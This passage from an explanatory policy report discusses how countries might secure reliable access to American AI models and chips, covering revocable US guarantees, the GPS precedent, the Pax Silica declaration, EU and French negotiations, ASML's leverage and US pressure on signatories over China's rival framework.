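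A later president could abandon such a promise. Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. Chavez therefore wants to test the guarantees in contracts under the American AI Exports Program and eventually put them into law. GPPi sees a risk that Washington could use that programme to offer restricted technology only to countries that buy American products for every part of their AI systems.

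The United States has gone further with the satellite navigation system GPS. In 2000 it stopped deliberately degrading the civilian signal, and in 2007 it committed to building future satellites without the ability to degrade it. The equivalent for a frontier model would be handing over the weights permanently, which is the form of access the US government has most reason to refuse.

### Chips, markets and Pax Silica

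A country can also make a cut-off harmful to the United States. Pax Silica brings together countries that supply different parts of the AI industry. Japan and South Korea contribute chip manufacturing, and Australia contributes critical minerals, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*. Mother Jones' *Tech Bros and the Trump administration are building an AI empire* (2026) reports that the declaration is not binding and had 24 signatories by September. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) says the EU committed to AI and supply-chain security, but does not mention access to models.

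France at first opposed EU membership. According to Reiners, it dropped its objections after receiving informal guarantees that the EU would not have to copy American export controls on chip technology, such as the chipmaking machines of the Dutch company ASML. Roberto Viola, the Commission's most senior digital official, then went to Washington to sign. His main request was guaranteed access to advanced American chips and AI models, but he did not receive even an informal guarantee.

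ASML gives Europe some leverage, because chip makers need its machines to produce the most advanced chips. But withholding new machines would take months or years to affect American AI developers, so Europe could not easily use that threat to answer an overnight cut-off. It would also cost ASML sales. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* adds that US export rules already apply to some chip-making equipment built abroad with American technology.

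AI companies' dependence on foreign customers may protect countries better. Anthropic says that 80% of its consumer use is outside the United States, according to The Straits Times, so a long ban on all foreigners would do the company great harm. A ban on France alone would cost it far less. Countries could protect each other by negotiating together, as the EU and Canada are considering, but Stanford FSI warns that Washington might try to break up such a group by making separate deals with its members.

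The United States has meanwhile considered asking countries for more loyalty without making their access more certain. A draft US letter in August warned 35 signatories of Pax Silica and a related AI statement that they could not also join China's rival framework, according to *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026). AI Central reports that only Kazakhstan had joined both. Governments that heeded the warning could still use the main fallback, because they can download GLM-5.3 without joining a Chinese organisation.
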